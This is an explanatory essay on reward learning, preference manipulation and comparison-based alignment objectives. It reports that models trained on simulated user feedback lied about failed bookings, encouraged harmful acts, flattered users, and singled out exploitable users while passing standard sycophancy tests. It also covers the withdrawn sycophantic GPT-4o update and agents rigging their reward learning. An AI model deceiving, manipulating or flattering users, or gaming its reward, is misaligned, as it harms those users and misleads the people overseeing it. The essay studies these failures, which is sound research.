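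A myopic system cannot plan to change someone in order to get more reward later, but it may still change them by accident. For example, it will choose clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, because it ignores the future. Myopia also makes a system less capable. Privileged reward works if the developer has picked the right preferences, but that leaves the original question of which preferences are right. The poet's ambition also shows that serving one set of preferences can still move a person away from them.

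ParetoUD guarantees that a policy scores at least as well as inaction under every reachable set of preferences. Often inaction is the only policy that qualifies, as in Bob's case. When others qualify, some can involve influence that the person would have rejected. Suppose the two-step example also has an item Y, worth 3 before the change and 1 after it, and that seeing Y does not change the user. Showing Y twice scores 6 by her initial preferences and 2 by the later ones, compared with 4 and 0 for showing N twice. Showing Y and then X scores 4 and 5, so ParetoUD allows that too, even though it changes her and she would initially have preferred Y twice.

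### When a system cannot steer what it learns

Carroll and colleagues assume that everyone's preferences are known. A system that learns the reward while acting may also be able to influence what it learns. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues give two conditions that limit this influence.

One example is a child who chooses which parent to ask for career advice and will adopt whichever career that parent recommends. Becoming a banker earns 10 under the banker reward, and becoming a doctor earns 1 under the doctor reward.

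A learning process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment determine the reward and the agent's actions only reveal those facts. Formally, some fixed probabilities P(R | environment) must exist such that, after any history,

P(R | history) = sum over environments of P(R | environment) × P(environment | history)

If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals the same fact, so the process meets this condition.

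The weaker condition, unriggability, requires only that the expected learned reward be the same whatever policy the agent follows. Suppose each parent independently says "banker" or "doctor" with equal probability. Asking either parent gives a 50% chance of each answer, so the child can't change the average. But when the parents disagree, the choice of parent still determines the career, so the process is influenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask.

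An agent that learns from a riggable process can act against its own interests under every reward it might learn. Suppose the child loses 1 point for asking the mother. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 point for being a doctor. Yet asking the father would have scored higher under both the banker reward (10 instead of 9) and the doctor reward (1 instead of 0). Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable process never leads to such a guaranteed loss, and that every riggable process does after some relabelling of its rewards.

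An unriggable process can still lead to odd behaviour. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards for a white win and a black win. Each reward still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable, but the swap rewards the agent for losing, which is much easier than winning.

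Armstrong and colleagues simulated an agent in a small grid, where it could collect money, worth 10 points to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 point to a doctor. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent avoided asking them which career to pursue and took the money. Because it was formally still undecided between the careers, it credited itself with 4.9 points, but it earned −0.1 under the correct reward.

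One way to remove an agent's incentive to tamper with its reward is to define the reward by what would have happened under some default policy. An agent told to maximize "the reward that will be in this envelope in an hour" has an incentive to write its own reward. It loses that incentive if it is told to maximize the reward that would have been in the envelope if nobody had switched it on. The natural shifts reward applies much the same idea to a person's preferences.

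In the two-step example, a system that surveys the user after showing her content learns that she prefers N if it showed N, and X if it showed X, so the learning process is riggable. Surveying her once beforehand makes the process uninfluenceable, but then the system can't respond if she changes her mind for good reasons. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable.

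### Training on users' feedback

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a chatbot are a survey of this kind. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, on such ratings from simulated users. After each round, the updated model held new conversations and received new ratings.

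They built four settings, and harmful behaviour appeared in all of them within a few rounds:

- In therapy conversations, the model encouraged users to pursue desires such as taking drugs.
- When a booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded.
- When users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the drawbacks.
- On political questions, it agreed with users' views however extreme they were.

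In the booking case, raters were misled about facts. The smoking case is closer to a change of preferences, because simulated users who took the harmful step enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model received more reward for getting them to take it. Williams and colleagues call this setting unrealistic.

In one experiment, only 2% of the simulated therapy users were willing to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from their background descriptions and behaved well with the rest. Standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxicity showed no difference between the trained model and the original.

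Adding safety data to training did little to prevent the behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. But in the booking setting, the model stopped claiming false successes and instead talked users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

Because the users were simulated, this is good evidence of what training can find when some feedback is exploitable, but weak evidence of how often real feedback is exploitable. Williams and colleagues also trained over conversations of up to 10 steps, where Carroll and colleagues' theory suggests stronger incentives to influence people. Harm did not increase much, which Williams and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

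OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

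Before release, a small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and released the model because of the positive user data. It later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and paying too little attention to how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve.

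The episode shows that users' ratings can favour behaviour that the developer rejects. It does not show that the update changed anyone's preferences, because that would require measuring the same people's preferences before and after the update.

### Whether assistants change what people want

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe a 28-day trial run with OpenAI. They analysed data from 981 people who had talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. At the start and end of the trial, participants said whether they would choose an AI, and whether they would choose a human, to discuss personal issues.

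| Assigned topic | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The researchers assigned the topics at random, so the difference between groups is evidence that personal conversations caused the shift. In two shorter experiments, they assigned people to discuss an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or a stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. All these choices are self-reported, and the researchers did not track whom participants actually turned to.

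The shift could also be ordinary learning. Participants found the AI more supportive and less judgmental than they had expected, and someone who discovers that a service is better than she thought has reason to use it more. Whether the system manipulated or informed her preferences depends on whether her new beliefs about it are right.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking, and had 2,028 British adults talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Yet users of the relationship-seeking versions were sadder when conversations ended and became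 more inclined to seek AI companionship. Four weeks of use brought no detectable benefit to their psychological or social health. Ratings from first conversations, the kind developers typically train on, therefore overstated how much people would like these models later.

Some influence on people's priorities fades quickly. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 US adults to advise people facing real dilemmas. Some first spent up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, instructed to help them think without recommending anything. The others read a fixed AI-written list of considerations. On a standard questionnaire, the conversations shifted people's priorities towards personal interests and away from social ones by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, relative to the fixed text. After one more task, done without AI, the difference was close to zero.

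Opinions can also move without an attempt to persuade. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, had 616 people discuss feminism aloud with a model that argued for it, argued against it or took no side. The versions that argued for or against feminism moved opinions in the direction they argued, and the version without an assigned side moved them towards feminism. Nearly all the conversations contained sycophancy, but it was not associated with opinion change.

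Sycophantic models can change how people judge their own conduct. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a more critical model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its responses 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) likewise found that their 1,000 participants generally preferred assistants that shared their opinions. A system trained on user ratings can therefore score higher by agreeing with its users or by persuading them to share its view.

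None of these studies trained a model on its effects on the same people, so they show that users can change but not that current training leads models to seek out such changes. They also don't settle which changes are acceptable. *DeliberationBench* (2026) proposes judging a model by comparing how people's views move after talking to it with how they moved in deliberative polls, in which citizens discuss a policy at length. *Constructive Alignment* proposes capping how far a system may move a person's preferences from where they would have been under a baseline policy, both at each step and in total. The cap applies to expected preferences, so a system could stay under it while changing some users completely. If seeing X completely changes a user's preferences, a system that shows X to each user with a probability of 10% completely changes about one user in ten, but the expected change per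 user is only a tenth as large.

### Changing preferences in the theorems

By Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues, if the available policies include an open set, a person's earlier and later preferences form a hackable pair unless they are equivalent or one is trivial. In the two-step example, N twice scores 4 and X twice scores 2 under the initial preferences, but under the later ones N twice scores 0 and X twice scores 8. A reward model that perfectly matched a user's preferences last year can therefore be a hackable proxy for her preferences now. Personalization does not avoid this because, as *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out, its target is the preferences a system currently infers.

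For a single reply, one can still define a fixed R as the score a person gives each reply after reading it. The theorems then apply without change, but a reply scores higher if it changes the person's preferences in its favor.

Enlarging the state restores a fixed reward over many steps. Carroll and colleagues prove that, once someone has chosen how to score whole histories, an ordinary Markov decision process with a fixed reward and the history in its state has the same optimal policies. For real-time reward, adding the person's current preferences to the state is enough. In the example, R then has four entries: 2 for N and 1 for X before the change, and 0 for N and 4 for X after it. Theorem 1 applies to this R, but the best policy under R is to show X twice. Changing the user raises the true reward, so a test based on that reward would not flag this as reward hacking. A proxy that penalizes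 influence would count as faulty.

The incentive remains even if the two sets of preferences are equivalent. Suppose that N is worth 2 and X is worth 1, and that seeing X doubles both values. Both sets of preferences favour showing N twice, which has a real-time reward of 2 + 2 = 4. But showing X and then N has a real-time reward of 1 + 4 = 5, so the system would show X first just to make the user more enthusiastic.

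Real-time reward also depends on a constant in the user's values that comparisons cannot measure. In the original example, subtracting 3 from both values after the change makes X worth 1 and N worth −3. The user would still make the same choices between X and N, but X twice now earns only 2, so N twice is best. In ordinary RLHF, this constant is harmless because the policy does not choose the prompt. Here the policy can choose which preferences the user has, so whether changing them is worthwhile depends on the constant.

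Carroll and colleagues argue that the numbers may not determine the right answer, even when all of them are known. They describe Diana, who is tired and doesn't want an AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once it does, she has more energy and wants it to nudge her whenever she is tired. Her case has the same states, actions and rewards as Bob's. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but a rule that uses only the numbers has to treat them alike. Someone has to decide that Diana's later preferences count for more than her earlier ones and that Bob's count for less, and build that decision into R before we can apply Theorem 1 to either case.

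## Objectives built on comparisons, without a reward

Every candidate for the true reward discussed so far assigns numbers to responses, but sometimes no numbers fit what raters choose. Suppose three raters compare three answers to one prompt. One ranks them A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A reward that agreed with the majority would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. Such a loop is called a Condorcet cycle.

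A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to these votes gives all three answers the same reward, because each wins half of its comparisons. It therefore predicts an even split for every pair, but the actual votes split two to one. Because the fitted reward is trivial, no proxy can be hackable with respect to it, however badly that proxy serves the raters.

### When a reward can match the majority

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, require only that a reward be higher for whichever of two responses more than half of the raters prefer. They prove that if no pair of responses ties, such a reward exists exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle.

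If the comparisons contain no cycles, some reward agrees with all of them. If every response lost to some other response, moving repeatedly from a response to one that beats it would eventually lead back to a response already visited, which makes a cycle. So without cycles, some response beats all the others, and social choice theorists call it the Condorcet winner. Giving it the highest reward, removing it, and repeating with the rest produces the required reward. Only cycles of three need to be checked, because any longer cycle contains one.

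Because the requirement is so weak, replacing the Bradley–Terry formula with another does not help when there is a cycle. Even without a cycle, the Bradley–Terry fit can miss the majority's choice, as in the earlier example where 60% of raters preferred A to B but B got the higher reward.

Liu and colleagues then asked how likely cycles are. In their simplest model, each rater independently picks a ranking of the n responses, with all rankings equally likely. With three or more raters, the chance of at least one cycle is at least

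1 − c₁ × exp(−c₂ × n)

for some positive constants c₁ and c₂. A short calculation for three raters shows why the chance rises so fast. Three raters can rank three responses in 216 ways, and 12 of these, or 5.6%, produce a cycle. Now divide a long list of responses into separate groups of three. The groups are independent, so each extra group multiplies the chance of having no cycle so far by 0.944. With 300 responses, the chance of at least one cycle is above 99%.

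The result also holds when some responses are better than others. Each response has a weight between two fixed limits, and a rater builds a ranking by repeatedly drawing from the remaining responses with probability proportional to weight. A Condorcet winner also becomes rare as the number of responses n grows, with a probability that falls roughly as 1/√n with three raters and almost as fast as 1/n with many.

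These theorems are about small panels, though. In the weighted model, one rater prefers A to B with probability w(A) / (w(A) + w(B)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with the logarithm of the weight as the reward. If unlimited raters voted on each pair, the majorities would follow the weights and never form a cycle. Cycles arise because a fixed number of raters judges more and more responses, and some close votes go against the weights. The result matters if R is the verdict of a particular panel, such as five named doctors, but it does not show that the preferences of a whole population are cyclic. A cycle in a whole population requires large groups with opposing rankings, as there would be if each ranking in the opening example belonged to a third of the population. When Liu and colleagues sampled random ways of dividing a population among the six possible rankings of three responses,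 about 6% of the divisions produced a cycle.

### Cycles in real data

Model judges are easy to test for cycles because a researcher can ask them about every pair. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) tested three judges on answers to questions that need a long explanation. The verdicts formed a cycle in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce cycles 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible outcomes for three answers are cycles. Jahan et al. also collected 1.3 million human preferences for the dataset but do not report how often these form cycles.

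Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found cycles on 4% to 8% of instructions with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, most often when the three models being compared were about equally good. With GPT-3.5-Turbo the rate was 21% to 23%, close to what random verdicts would produce. But when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions and ran each comparison in both orders, they found no cycles among 20 models. Cycles on single prompts may therefore largely cancel out in a leaderboard, but a policy is still exposed to them during training because it learns from individual prompts.

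A single judge can have cyclic preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains cycles in a language model's repeated choices as a mixture of several orderings, each consistent in itself. Cycles can also arise when the criterion changes between comparisons. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) builds them from existing ratings by comparing some pairs of responses on honesty and others on helpfulness, which yielded test sets of 216 to 363 items. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated measures such as accuracy, speed and output length as voters and found at least one cycle among language models in 51 of 57 exam subjects. That is a low bar, since the search covered every set of three metrics and needed only one cycle per subject.

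The evidence in these papers is thinner for human labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that cycles are more common on subjective prompts, but gives no rate. Its method corrects or gives less weight to labels that form a cycle and contradict a trusted reward model. This removes mistakes, but it would also remove real disagreement of the kind in the opening example, and no one could tell from the resulting reward model that the disagreement had existed.

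### A game between two policies

The alternative to a reward is a preference function P(y over z), the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers y to z. The only condition is that P(y over z) and P(z over y) add up to 1. For two policies π and ρ,

P(π over ρ) = sum over responses y and z of π(y) × ρ(z) × P(y over z)

Now imagine a game in which two players each choose a policy, and each player's payoff is the chance that a rater prefers their response. The objective is the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

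maximize over π: the minimum over ρ of P(π over ρ)

The game treats both players alike, so von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem implies that some policy wins at least half of its comparisons with every other policy, and that no policy can guarantee more than half. If both players choose this policy, neither can gain by switching, which makes this a Nash equilibrium. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues named such a policy the von Neumann winner in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015), which studied problems such as choosing between search engines' rankings of results based on users' relative feedback.

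The opening example has only one such policy. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of giving A, B and C. The policy's chance of winning is 1/2 + (c − b)/6 against always A, 1/2 + (a − c)/6 against always B, and 1/2 + (b − a)/6 against always C. None of these can be below 1/2, so c ≥ b, a ≥ c and b ≥ a, and each probability must be 1/3.

| Policy | Wins against always A | Wins against always B | Wins against always C |
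|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| Always B | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Always C | 67% | 33% | 50% |
| Each a third of the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The equilibrium changes smoothly as the group sizes change. Suppose 40% of raters rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. The equilibrium gives A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. The Bradley–Terry fit gives B the highest reward, because B wins 55% of its comparisons on average, so a policy optimized hard enough always gives B. Yet 65% of raters prefer A to B. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) point out in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that when the groups are almost equal, a tiny shift in their sizes can change which answer such a policy always gives.

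Liu and colleagues proved that, without ties, the equilibrium consists of a single response exactly when there is a Condorcet winner, and that response is then the only equilibrium. This holds even if there is a cycle among worse responses. Without a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium randomizes over several responses. It never uses a response outside the top group, the smallest set whose members all beat everything outside it. In more than a million simulated sets of search rankings, Dudík and colleagues never found an equilibrium that used more than five rankings, and most used one or three.

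Adding copies does not disturb the equilibrium either. If the opening example had two identical versions of A, they would split A's one-third probability. Near-copies can, however, change a fitted reward, as Procaccia and colleagues showed with their descriptions of Paris.

### Three ways of learning it

Munos and colleagues train a network that reads two responses and estimates P for the pair. With enough data, its estimate is simply the share of people who prefer one to the other, so it does not depend on which other responses are in the dataset, as a fitted reward does. Their method, Nash learning from human feedback, adds the usual KL penalty to both players' payoffs, which makes the equilibrium unique. In each round, the policy plays against an opponent that blends the current policy with the reference policy:

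opponent(y) is proportional to π(y)^(1 − ητ) × reference(y)^(ητ)

new π(y) is proportional to opponent(y) × exp(η × P(y over opponent))

Here τ is the strength of the penalty and η is the step size. They prove that after T rounds, with suitable step sizes, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy is at most 8 / (τ² × (T + 1)). At τ = 0.1, the bound falls to 0.1 after about 8,000 rounds. The proof applies to policies stored as a table of probabilities. For language models, they use an approximation that scores a sampled response by comparing it with one from the opponent.

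Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, showed that one player is enough to find the equilibrium. Because the game is symmetric, two identical players that start from the same policy receive identical updates and stay identical, so a single policy can train against itself. Each response's reward is the share of the policy's own other responses that it beats, so the reward changes as the policy does. In the opening example, C has the highest reward when the policy mostly gives A, B when it mostly gives C, and A when it mostly gives B. The latest policy can therefore cycle, while the average over all rounds approaches the equilibrium.

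In one experiment with a simulated four-legged robot, for any finishing position on a circle, the preference function favoured one slightly further around, so every position lost to another. During training, the robot's finishing point repeatedly moved around the full circle.

Both methods have access to the preference function. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) studies what can be guaranteed when that function has to be learned from n comparisons. Its offline method again builds a plausible set, this time of preference functions instead of rewards, by keeping every function that fits the data about as well as the best one. It then picks the policy with the best worst case over these functions and all opponents. The policy's shortfall from the equilibrium is at most a constant times √(C/n), where C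 measures how poorly the data cover the comparisons that matter.

For language models, C is probably enormous. Ye and colleagues cite RLHF runs in which the average response became more than exp(25), or about 70 billion, times as likely as under the starting model. They conclude that a fixed dataset is unlikely to be enough and propose collecting new comparisons during training. In each round, a second policy is chosen to produce responses for which the learned function's predictions are most uncertain. After enough rounds, one of the policies is within any chosen distance of the equilibrium, provided the model class contains the true preference function.

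### Experiments against reward-based training

Swamy and colleagues compared self-play with a reward model that they kept updating during training. On three options with cyclic preferences, self-play found the equilibrium almost exactly, while the reward-based policy typically settled on one option. On simulated robot tasks where preferences came from an ordinary reward, self-play learned as fast or faster. But when they flipped some labels at random, the reward model did noticeably better in some environments, probably because fitting a model averages out the noise. They did not test language models.

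Munos and colleagues tested their method on summaries of Reddit posts, with PaLM 2 as the judge. Their best variant beat an RLHF model in 59.8% of comparisons, and pure self-play beat it in 48.9%. A policy trained only to beat the starting model won 94.3% of comparisons against that model but 14.8% against the RLHF model. The researchers say they wanted to show that the method works in practice, not that it is better than RLHF, since the two approaches rely on different learned models.

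Ye and colleagues trained a reward model and a preference model from the same 8-billion-parameter starting point on the same data. On a standard test, the preference model chose the better answer to reasoning problems 94.8% of the time, against 87.8% for the reward model, and the two were within two points of each other on the other categories. Reasoning problems usually have right answers, so preference cycles are unlikely to explain the gap. Seeing both answers side by side may simply make the comparison easier. Their online method beat a model trained on fixed data in 78% of comparisons. This is weak evidence about the effect of dropping the reward, because only the online method received fresh labels, and the preference model that supplied them also judged the result. When GPT-4 was both the judge and the opponent, the online model still won more often, 17.7% of the time compared with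 9.4% for the model trained on fixed data.

### Tests from social choice theory

Voting theorists judge a rule by properties such as Condorcet consistency, which means choosing the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. The equilibrium has this property. RLHF generally does not, though this also depends on how developers collect labels. Dong and colleagues cite a 2025 result that RLHF is Condorcet consistent when a single person labels each pair. A response that wins all its comparisons then gets the highest reward. But one person's choice now counts as the majority for each pair, so the guarantee applies to the recorded labels, not to what most people want.

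*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) examines games whose payoff is a function of the preference probability. Many such functions guarantee Condorcet consistency and keep the policy inside the top group, so these properties do not depend on getting the probabilities exactly right. But no smooth function achieves preference matching, giving each response in proportion to people's preferences for it.

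Liu and colleagues' claim that the method can preserve minority preferences holds only in some cases. If 60% of raters prefer A to B and there are no other responses, the equilibrium always gives A, and the other 40% never get their choice. Apart from any variety the KL penalty preserves, responses vary only when majority preferences among the top responses form a cycle.

*Fundamental Limits* also notes that in several current preference models, P(y over z) and P(z over y) don't add up to 1. Position bias is one cause, and averaging the two orders corrects it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that some of the links between social choice theory and these training methods appear only in preprints and are not yet settled practice.

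### Hacking without a reward

Munos and colleagues suggest that optimizing preferences directly might avoid reward hacking. Ye and colleagues observe that the problem remains, because a policy can rank best under the learned preference function and still do badly under the true one. One can then define hacking as a policy beating the reference policy under the learned function but losing to it under the true function.

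This can happen if the opening example has a fourth answer, D, that is confident and wrong. No rater has compared D with the other answers, but 80% of raters would prefer each of the others to it. The learned function is exactly right about A, B and C, but it estimates that 60% of raters prefer D to each of them. Those estimates make D the Condorcet winner, so the learned equilibrium always gives D. If the reference policy gives A, B and C equally often, the new policy loses to it 80% to 20%. The pessimistic method would avoid D as long as its set of functions included one in which D loses badly.

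Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues also applies here, because the chance of beating a fixed reference policy is an ordinary reward. The learned and true preference functions each define such a reward, and the two rewards usually form a hackable pair.

The idea that training made a policy worse than before does not carry over to objectives built only on comparisons, because preferences can form a cycle. Suppose response C wins two to one against A, B wins two to one against C, and A wins two to one against B. If a model that always gives A is updated to always give C, then B, then A again, each version beats the previous one, but the final model is the same as the first. This can't happen with a true reward, because three successive increases would leave the reward higher than it started.

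The results of Munos and colleagues contain a loop of this kind. One of their Nash policies beat the RLHF model in 51.0% of comparisons, the RLHF model beat the self-play model in 51.1%, and the self-play model beat the Nash policy in 51.2%. The margins are small enough to be noise, but a developer who always switched to the winner of the latest comparison could cycle through the three models indefinitely.

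"Loses to the reference policy" keeps its meaning because it compares only two policies, but the result depends on which reference is used. If the reference policy always gives A, then always giving C is an improvement and always giving B is hacking, at least if the learned function favoured B. If the reference policy always gives B, then always giving C loses to it.

A developer who wants one score for each policy can use its win rate against its toughest opponent. The guarantees of Ye and colleagues apply to this score with a KL penalty added. In the opening example, always giving A, B or C scores 33% and the equal mixture scores 50%, so switching between the three answers around the loop no longer raises the score. But this score is not an average of fixed rewards, since mixing three policies that score 33% produces one that scores 50%. The original proof of Theorem 1 therefore does not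 cover it. The alternative proof requires a score that changes smoothly, but this one has a kink wherever the toughest opponent changes.

### The true preference function

Objectives without a reward still need a standard of correctness. They replace R with a true preference function, P*, which a developer has to define and then learn. P* assumes less than R because it can contain cycles, but most of the earlier difficulties still apply. Crowd workers and experts have different preference functions, and a single user's preference function changes over a month of talking to the model. Like recorded choices, P* includes picks that raters made without having a preference, and it measures how many people prefer an answer but not how much it matters.

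The guarantees also assume that the learner could represent P* exactly and that raters' choices are random draws from it. P* therefore includes raters' consistent mistakes, and the equilibrium is a policy that no rival can beat under P*, whether or not its answers are right.
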